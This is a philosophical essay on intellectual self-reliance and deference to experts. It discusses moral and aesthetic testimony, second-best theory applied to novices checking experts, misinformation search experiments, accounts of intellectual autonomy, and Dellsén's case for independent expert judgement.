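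With only one lifetime, people have to choose what to try to understand for themselves. An evening spent on De Morgan's rule can't be spent learning Spanish, and few people would give up either to work out the molecular formula of caffeine. Someone with unlimited time wouldn't have to choose. She could accept her cardiologist's diagnosis this month, spend ten years coming to understand it, and then start on particle physics. Unlimited time would take away her best excuse for deferring without also trying to understand, but it would give her no reason to stop deferring. If she refused to believe De Morgan's rule until she saw why it held, she would spend several weeks without an opinion about it and end up understanding it no better than if she had accepted it from the start.

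Being told an answer sometimes spoils the work, as it would have spoiled Edward's Sudoku. But understanding requires discovering why something is true, and an expert who says only that it is true leaves the hearer to do that.

Levy also recommends relying on experts for knowledge and doing research for understanding, but he thinks Matheson overlooks a danger. A layperson who looks into the evidence will often think it contradicts the experts, and she may then give up a true belief. Levy's remedy is what he calls exploratory inquiry. When school pupils test Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it, they often get the wrong result, but they assume that they made a mistake rather than that the law is false. Levy thinks laypeople who look into climate science should likewise treat any conflict with the experts as a sign that their own inquiry has gone wrong.

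This may sound like deciding the answer in advance, but if the columns of Dana's table had failed to match, it would have been sensible for her to check her entries before writing to the publisher. Levy also allows that enough failures, of enough different kinds, can begin to count against the experts on questions that laypeople can investigate. The long-lived inquirer can give her own results more weight as she learns. In her first year, a tracing that doesn't match the textbook is very weak evidence that the textbook is wrong, but after decades of practice it may be good evidence.

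Levy gives an odd example of how someone can gain understanding while losing knowledge. A person who researches the collapse of the World Trade Center may end up believing a conspiracy theory, and so lose knowledge that most people have. Yet she may understand the official account better than they do, and be able to say what would have happened if a plane had struck at a different angle. Her research was worth something, but she would have done better to leave the conclusion to the engineers.

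Matheson thinks that trying to understand an answer can be worthwhile even if the attempt produces no understanding. He imagines Carl, who accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and reads several books and papers to find out why it is right. Carl is bad at statistics and can't see how the data support the conclusion. Matheson also imagines Pam, a philosophy student who spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time. She is inclined to think the answer has to do with psychological states, but she knows that professional philosophers are deeply divided, and Matheson says this disagreement prevents her from being justified in believing her own answer.

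Both of them may still come to understand the debate, including the possible answers and the arguments for and against them. This can also make it easier to tell who the experts are. They may stumble on the answer to some other question, as happened with penicillin and Velcro. They may also become humbler by finding out what they can't do. Matheson concedes in a note that there may be other ways to learn humility, and that a run of successes could make someone arrogant.

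More time would help Carl much more than Pam. He could retake statistics as often as he needed, and if he has enough talent he will eventually follow the data. Pam could study for a century and become an expert herself, but the others might still disagree with her. She would then have to decide whether her arguments were good enough to set against the judgement of people who know as much as she does.

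### Eleanor and her friend

In Hills's best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they wouldn't object if Eleanor had taken her friend's word about the tax code.

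According to Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Hills thinks that an ordinary adult has strong reasons not to take anyone's word on moral questions, even an expert's, though she thinks there are probably exceptions. She objects that Eleanor has no moral understanding, since Eleanor turns down a steak because of what her friend said and not because of anything to do with cows. Hills thinks that a person needs moral understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to be fully virtuous. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass". Boyd reports that Hills still thinks Eleanor can learn moral truths from her friend, because she believes that denying this leads either to scepticism about moral knowledge or to an implausible view of testimony.

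A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives us at best moral knowledge, and that moral understanding matters in ways that knowledge doesn't. It doesn't follow that Eleanor does anything bad by believing her friend. She can believe her friend tonight and start reading about farming tomorrow, and she will probably understand the question just as well as if she had suspended judgement until then. As with Dana, we can object if Eleanor stops there, but not to her believing her friend.

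The friend can also help with the next stage. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony that is more cooperative than the kind the hearer simply defers to. Eleanor could ask what exactly is wrong with eating meat, whether it matters how the animal lived, and what her friend thinks about eating fish.

Paulina Sliwa goes further and defends moral deference itself. She thinks moral testimony works like any other testimony, and people ask for moral advice all the time. Suppose a woman has to divide her late mother's belongings among her brothers and herself. She knows she is likely to favour herself without noticing, so she asks a friend outside the family what would be fair, and does what he says. Most people would think better of her for it. Something would be badly wrong with her if she had to ask something as elementary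 as whether she may steal from her brothers, but the problem would be her ignorance, and asking would be the best thing she could do about it.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Knutzen notes that on Sliwa's account people can acquire moral understanding from testimony. This fits a little awkwardly with Sliwa's point about experience. If a man understands what is wrong with humiliating people partly because somebody once humiliated him, a friend who has never been humiliated may not be able to learn all of it by listening to him.

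David Enoch defends moral deference by appealing to the risk of doing wrong. Suppose a hospital manager who decides which patients to treat first gets 30 out of 100 hard cases wrong, while a colleague she could ask would get 15 wrong. If she insists on using her own judgement, she will treat about fifteen more patients unfairly. Edward could refuse help with his Sudoku because nobody else would suffer if he got it wrong, but the manager would be putting other people at risk for the sake of her own moral education. Knutzen, who is sceptical of moral deference, agrees that refusing to defer in such a case can be reckless.

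The weak point in Enoch's argument is that the manager has to know her colleague's judgement is better, as Fricker's principle also requires. We can judge a cardiologist by their certificate and their patients' recoveries, but no one can check an adviser's moral opinions against results in the same way. Thoughtful, well-informed people also disagree on questions like Eleanor's, so Fricker's principle would rarely allow her to believe one of them simply on trust. It would allow this much more often in cases like the inheritance, where the adviser's only advantage is that he doesn't want the furniture.

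### Arctic foxes

Knutzen thinks both sides of this dispute have overlooked the difference between forming a moral belief on someone's word and keeping it on that basis. Suppose you tell him how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, and twenty years later he still believes it only because you said so. Nobody would mind. Now suppose you tell him that it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. If your word is still his only reason for thinking so after twenty years, that seems disappointing, even if he was right to believe you at first.

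Lack of time can't explain this contrast. People are as short of time for ethics as for zoology, so if lack of time were the only excuse for deferring, it would excuse both beliefs equally. And if deferring always fell short of an ideal and only lack of time excused it, we ought to be disappointed in anyone who had twenty free years and never went to look at the foxes.

The contrast is sharper for a long-lived inquirer. If she has had three centuries to visit Kamchatka and never has, she has done nothing shameful. If in all that time she has never asked herself what would be wrong with exterminating a species, she seems worse than a busy person who believes the same thing on the same testimony. Knutzen himself says that people should form moral beliefs by deference only when the matter is urgent, since otherwise they can suspend judgement and think. He also says that they may sometimes have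 morally better things to do than reflect. An inquirer with unlimited time could seldom use either excuse.

So having more free time makes moral deference look worse, but makes little difference to deference about foxes or charmed particles. This suggests that the general feeling against taking people's word may get some of its strength from moral cases. That fits the views of Shieber's Kant and Mary Shepherd, who both limited the demand to think for oneself to a few subjects.

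Morality may also feel different because there is nobody to defer to. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists among the possible explanations that there is no moral knowledge, or that testimony can't pass it on. If there were no moral knowledge, we could learn nothing about self-reliance from the contrast with physics. Even if there is some, we may find it hard to believe that Eleanor's friend is reliable, though the example stipulates it. But deference still seems disappointing when the adviser plainly does know better. A man who grew up in a racist household and distrusts his own reactions is wise to ask a colleague whether a joke was insulting, though we would still hope that in twenty years he could tell for himself.

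Hills would say that by then he should have acquired moral understanding. Knutzen thinks this can't be a complete explanation, because our chances of understanding vary from one question to another. If our reason for not deferring is that we may come to understand the question ourselves, then a person who is likely to understand the ethics of eating meat but not the ethics of torture should defer more readily about torture. It would also follow that people who are less clever or less educated than their friends should defer more than their friends do. Knutzen finds these consequences dubious. They would matter less to the long-lived inquirer, who has as many chances to understand as she wants, though she may still lack the talent for some harder questions.

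Knutzen's own explanation is that people owe one another reasons for how they behave. Tammy is a vegetarian because Sam, who is thoughtful about such things, told her she ought to be. If somebody asks Tammy why she doesn't eat meat and she answers that Sam told her not to, that person learns something about Sam but very little about why eating meat might be wrong. The same person would be satisfied to hear that Tammy had learned from a zoologist how far arctic foxes range.

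Knutzen adds that moral rules are often mistaken, and that a society is more likely to notice this if many people think about them independently. He admits that the same is true of science, but there a few specialists can do the thinking while everyone else pays for it and uses the results. Ordinary adults can't contribute much to particle physics, but they can contribute to moral discussion because it uses concepts, such as fairness and cruelty, that they have applied all their lives. This argument is convincing, though some moral questions, such as how to test drugs on people who can't consent, also require knowledge that most people don't have.

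### Beauty at second hand

Aesthetic judgements also seem odd when they rest on someone else's word. If the woman who stayed at home tells her colleagues that the pianist played beautifully last night, they will assume she was at the concert. She could avoid misleading them by saying he apparently played beautifully. Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience, and that one person can pass them on to another only within very narrow limits.

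His principle seems too strong if it means she has no reason to believe her friend. If the friend has good taste and they have usually agreed about pianists, it would be sensible for her to buy a ticket for the next recital. She has a reason to think the playing was beautiful, but she hasn't heard it, and most of the value of beautiful playing is in hearing it.

Unlimited time would help the long-lived inquirer only with works that still exist. She could read every novel that critics have praised, but she can't attend last night's concert or see Agathon's tragedy *Antheus*, which is lost. Aristotle says in the *Poetics* that Agathon invented the plot and the characters' names, and that the play was no less enjoyable for it. She can reasonably believe him, and no one would be disappointed in her if she were still relying on his word three hundred years later.

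## Whether an ideal for an unlimited inquirer should guide a limited one

Even if self-reliance is best for the superior being, it doesn't follow that the rest of us should come as close to it as we can, or that a patient who will never be a cardiologist should at least read a few articles before she believes what a cardiologist tells her. Fricker didn't draw this conclusion, although she allowed that we might regret not being like the superior being.

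Ahlstrom-Vij grants for the sake of argument that self-reliance is an ideal. He compares it to an ideal political state that people could reach only through a bloody revolution. The state would still be ideal, but people might have no reason to aim at it, and if the revolution were bloody enough, they would have reason not to. Similarly, people with ordinary limits who stopped taking anyone's word would know far less than they do now. So even if Ted's blind trust in his sources keeps him from pursuing the ideal, Ahlstrom-Vij doubts there is anything wrong with that.

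The analogy is less persuasive for the long-lived inquirer. Revolutions end, so someone who will live forever might accept a few terrible centuries to reach the ideal state afterwards, but someone with forty years left would suffer through the revolution and die before it ended.

It also leaves room for people who prefer gradual change to a complete break. A patient who spends an evening reading a few articles takes a small step towards self-reliance without giving up testimony. The harm of giving up testimony entirely is no objection to that step. To object, we would have to show that a step towards an ideal can itself make things worse.

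### The theory of the second best

Economists have a theorem about steps of this kind, the general theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1956 (Gradoz 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). If an optimum requires several conditions and something prevents us from meeting one of them, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others, and meeting one more of them may leave us worse off.

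Suppose a region's only cement maker charges high prices and pollutes a river without paying for the damage. A perfectly efficient economy would have neither the monopoly nor the free pollution. But if nobody can make cement makers pay for the pollution, breaking up the monopoly could do more harm than good, because lower prices would increase cement production and pollute the river more.

The proof of the general theorem of second best doesn't depend on anything specific to economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends the theorem to abstract principles about what we should aim at.

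The superior being reads every heart tracing correctly, and she always goes by her own reading. A novice can copy the second habit today by ignoring her cardiologist, but she can't copy the first. Say that he is right 95 per cent of the time, that she is right in a proportion *a* of cases, and that she goes by her own reading in a proportion *w* of them, which she picks without regard to difficulty. Her chance of ending up with the right answer is

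*wa* + (1 − *w*) × 0.95 = 0.95 + *w*(*a* − 0.95).

The last term is negative if *a* is below 0.95, which is the track-record argument for pre-emption in symbols.

| Her own accuracy | Always follows the cardiologist | Follows herself one time in five | Always follows herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 95% | 96% | 100% |

A novice in the top row who follows her own judgment one time in five becomes a little more like the superior being, but she also makes more than twice as many mistakes, twelve in a hundred instead of five.

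The theorem shows only that a step towards the ideal may do harm, and it can be hard to tell when it will. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The phrase recalls J. H. Clapham's complaint in 1922 that economists sorted industries into types without being able to say which industries belonged to each type. Similarly, a novice usually doesn't know which row of the table applies to her.

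The table also applies only if she acts on what she finds. If she reads the tracing and then gives the cardiologist's answer anyway, she loses only the time she spent. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence. Checking a little for oneself is therefore dangerous only for people who give their own findings too much weight or can't tell when their evidence is bad. We can learn how common these errors are only by studying what people do.

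### What happened when novices checked

Social media companies and government agencies often advise people to look up a suspicious story online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments. In the first, 3,006 people in the United States saw news articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding whether each article was true, and did not prompt the others. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was treated as the correct answer.

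Thirteen of the articles were false or misleading. People who were not encouraged to search rated these articles true about 30 per cent of the time, and encouraging people to search raised the figure by 5.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. In the next three experiments, each person judged an article, searched, and then judged it again.

| Experiment | People who judged false articles | Rise in the chance of rating one true |
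|---|---|---|
| New articles, two separate groups | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| New articles, judged before and after searching | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
| The same articles three to six months later | 982 | 6.6 points |
| Articles about COVID-19, June 2020 | 386 | 6.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true after they searched. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false. Some people may change their answer just because they are asked twice, but that can't explain the result of the first experiment, in which each person judged an article once.

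Aslett and colleagues recruited 1,677 people for their fifth experiment and recorded the Google results of those who searched. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. When no reliable outlet has covered a story, a search for its distinctive phrases mostly finds other unreliable sites that have copied it. Someone who finds the story on five sites may mistake copies of a single report for independent confirmation.

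Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so it didn't simply make them worse judges. They seem to have become more willing to believe obscure outlets, which helped them when the outlet was right. A much smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect on false claims. After its 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. So a search can help or harm, probably depending on what people find, and many novices can't tell which has happened.

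This is roughly what the theory of the second best would lead us to expect. The people who searched had adopted one of a good inquirer's habits without her skill in judging sources. But the experiments don't compare checking with deference, because the people who didn't search were also judging the articles for themselves. Nor did the searchers become more self-reliant in Fricker's sense, since they were reading what other strangers had written. The experiments show that limited people who check more sometimes do worse than those who check less, but not how either group would have compared with people who just believed the fact-checkers.

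These experiments can't show how well an unlimited inquirer would do. Aslett and colleagues varied whether people searched, but not their skill or spare time, and the participants spent a few minutes on Google. An unlimited inquirer could trace a story to the first site that published it, interview everyone it mentions, and keep a record for a century of which outlets were right.

### Autonomy without self-reliance

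If limited people shouldn't imitate the superior being, they need an ideal of their own, and several philosophers offer one, which they call autonomy. Nathan King, whose slogan is that we should think for ourselves but not by ourselves, says this virtue includes relying on others "neither too much nor too little" (quoted in Levy 2023, *Against Intellectual Autonomy*). Aristotle also described virtues as avoiding too much and too little, and he pointed out that the right amount of food for the wrestler Milo would be too much for a beginner. Similarly, the right amount of reliance on others might be none for the superior being and a great deal for the patient. The patient can then have the same virtue as the superior being without trying to live as that being does.

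King's definition doesn't specify how much reliance is too much for the patient. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood try to say more by describing an autonomous person as someone whom others have properly regulated through teaching, criticism and example. She makes these influences her own by understanding them. She is sometimes very cautious about testimony and sometimes trusts it completely. Their example is a Catholic layperson who knows her tradition so well that she naturally thinks in its terms and can improvise with them.

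Levy objects that hardly anyone understands a tradition this well. Believers who know that God is supposed to be everywhere at once still tend to picture him finishing one task before he starts another. A patient who understood cardiology that deeply would not need a cardiologist's guidance, so she would be autonomous only where she no longer depended on anyone. Roberts and Wood also suggest a weaker condition, under which a person need only understand why a source deserves its authority, and the patient can meet it. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks their account could count Ted as autonomous because his sources are reliable, but the weaker condition may exclude him.

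On another account, the patient must be able to answer for her beliefs. In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini contrasts someone who takes another person's word with someone indoctrinated by a guru. The first is autonomous if she could consider reasons not to trust the speaker. The guru's follower may be able to recite reasons for believing him, but she can no longer consider that he might be wrong. Tanesini admits that a person can be autonomous in this sense and still think badly.

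As Levy describes Benjamin Elzinga's relational account, good thinking takes skill with concepts and confidence in one's own mind. Relations with other people help produce both, and are also part of what they consist in. For example, a woman whose doctors have laughed at her symptoms for years may stop trusting her own sense that something is wrong, and more free time wouldn't restore that trust. Elzinga and Tanesini would probably disagree about a long-lived inquirer who spent a century alone. Tanesini thinks a thinker with no contact with others could still be autonomous, since she could answer to herself. But if confidence consists partly in how others treat us, it is harder to see how the inquirer could keep hers.

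C. Thi Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* gives the most practical advice for people with limited time and resources. Nguyen distinguishes direct autonomy, which is understanding the reasons for oneself, from delegational autonomy, which is choosing for good reasons whom to trust when one can't understand. A layperson can often choose well by looking at results. Anybody can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. People outside aeronautical engineering can't check the engineers' calculations, but they can see that planes don't generally fall out of the sky. Nguyen calls such checks litmus tests. They can also support trust in fields whose results are harder to see, because a person who trusts nuclear engineers on their results has some reason to trust the physicists those engineers rely on.

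Nguyen also explains why understanding a little of an expert's reasoning can be worse than understanding none. Suppose a physical therapist teaches a man an exercise for stiff shoulders. It works, and he understands it well enough to teach it to his friends, but he doesn't know that it is useless for stiffness caused by a car accident and makes a rare nerve problem worse. So Nguyen thinks experts should sometimes keep their methods to themselves and give people only a result, with clear instructions for using it. This conflicts with the advice we could draw from Bill and the butter studies, that experts should give their sources. Probably both are right in different cases, since Bill needed to know when to go back to his expert, while the man with stiff shoulders started acting as an expert himself.

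Nguyen imagines having unlimited copies of himself and sending each one to graduate school in a different field. He would no longer be short of time, but the copies would come back reasoning in ways he couldn't follow, so he would have to trust them too.

### Levy's objection to the word

Levy thinks these philosophers describe a real virtue but name it badly. He imagines a planet just like ours, except that its philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They explain that it means knowing whom to refuse to listen to, and when, and that in practice it usually requires listening respectfully. They would agree with us about every case, but the name would make them too tolerant of people who interrupt. Levy thinks the word "autonomy" similarly encourages people to do their own research when they should listen to someone else.

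His evidence for this harm is thin. He notes that educated people who mock those who "do their own research" usually accuse them of not having really done any, which suggests that both sides admire self-reliance. But one of his sources is Urban Dictionary, and he admits that he knows of no systematic study.

Levy would call the virtue "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly, who thinks we need both interdependence and autonomy. Battaly describes a person who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. She says this person has been too autonomous but not too reluctant to consult others, because nobody else knows the answer. Levy replies that others could have told this person that nobody knows. This seems right, and it applies to experts too, because the question draws on several sciences and no one has mastered them all.

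Simpson and Handfield (2025) argue in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* that Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* leaves too little room for doubt. Levy claims that it is rational to defer to the authorities in one's community without much questioning, even if one ends up believing that the earth is a few thousand years old. His reason is that people have built up so much knowledge by copying one another, often without understanding what they copied.

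Simpson and Handfield imagine a cult whose clever and charismatic leader announces the date on which the world will end. The date passes, and he explains that he meant next year. In Nguyen's terms, the prophecy came with a litmus test, which it failed. A follower who can't assess the leader's astronomy should still notice that something is wrong and stop believing him. Yet he has the same marks of authority as before, so if she followed a rule of deferring to people who have them, she would keep believing him.

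Levy's paper on autonomy is less open to this objection, because he says there that good deference always involves some judgement about whether a claim is plausible. But the more judgement he allows, the less he disagrees with those who want to keep the old name. Simpson and Handfield agree with him that improving people's sources usually does more good than urging them to think critically. They add that somebody has to decide which sources are good, so a community needs some people who question and others who mostly defer.

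### Thinking independently for other people's sake

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Finnur Dellsén argues that experts are the ones who should judge independently, and that they should do it for everyone else's benefit. Dellsén doesn't claim that an expert who ignores her colleagues is more likely to be right, since she would do just as well by copying colleagues who are as good as she is. But experts who copy one another make the same mistakes, so a layperson who hears them all agree learns no more than he would from one of them.

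Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a condition, and each of its two cardiologists diagnoses it in 90 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. If they judge independently, both diagnose it in 81 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, so a diagnosis from both is right about 98.8 per cent of the time. If one always copies the other, that falls to 90 per cent.

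Dellsén proves a more general result. He measures how much a group's members depend on one another by dividing the chance that they all accept a hypothesis by the product of their individual chances of accepting it. In the clinic, this ratio is 0.41/0.25, or 1.64, for the independent doctors, and 0.5/0.25, or 2, if one copies the other. Suppose the members of two groups are individually just as likely to accept a hypothesis, and the groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. The group with more dependence agrees more often overall, so its extra agreements must come when the hypothesis is false. Its consensus is therefore weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true.

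The second assumption is false in the clinic, because copying also makes the doctors agree more often when a patient really has the condition. Dellsén shows that the independent group's consensus is still more reliable if the difference in dependence is large enough to outweigh this. The difference is large enough in the clinic, because copying multiplies the dependence by 1.22 and the chance of agreeing on a true diagnosis by only 1.11.

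Dellsén concedes that independence has a drawback. The independent cardiologists disagree about 18 per cent of their patients, who then have no consensus to rely on. A community that needs an answer quickly may do better with experts who listen to one another sooner.

An expert who ignores her colleagues may also seem irrational, or guilty of the egoism that Zagzebski criticises. Dellsén answers by separating what an expert believes from what she accepts when she speaks as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion can set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. If the first doctor is very good, she may privately believe his diagnosis is right, but she has still given the patient the second reading of the evidence they asked for.

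In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén calls this reason altruistic, and doubts that experts can rely on benefiting from their own independence. Independent experts may disagree without pushing one another towards the truth in the way John Stuart Mill hoped. From the late nineteenth century until well into the 1920s, German scientists who studied vision were split between followers of Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought the eye had three kinds of colour receptor, and followers of Ewald Hering, who thought it had four. Neither side persuaded the other, and both largely ignored outsiders who proposed compromises. Dellsén thinks the quarrel probably held the field back.

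His main example of useful independence is climate science, in which about 97 per cent of experts agree that human activity has helped to warm the planet. Their agreement deserves far more trust than the word of a few powerful colleagues, because thousands of them have judged the evidence for themselves, often using different evidence. Laypeople, unlike experts, have no duty to do this, since nobody consults them about the climate, and if everyone worked it out alone, nobody would be left to use the consensus.

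This reason for independence applies even to an inquirer who is nothing like the superior being. If the superior being never makes a mistake, people who want the truth can just ask her, and they gain nothing by comparing her answer with anyone else's. Independence is useful in fallible experts, and the long-lived inquirer becomes one only when other people begin to consult her. In her first year of physics, nobody needs her opinion. By year 280, she has measured the lifespan of charmed particles from scratch, and other physicists have good reason to want the figure she had before she opened the library's envelope, even if she now believes the library's figure.
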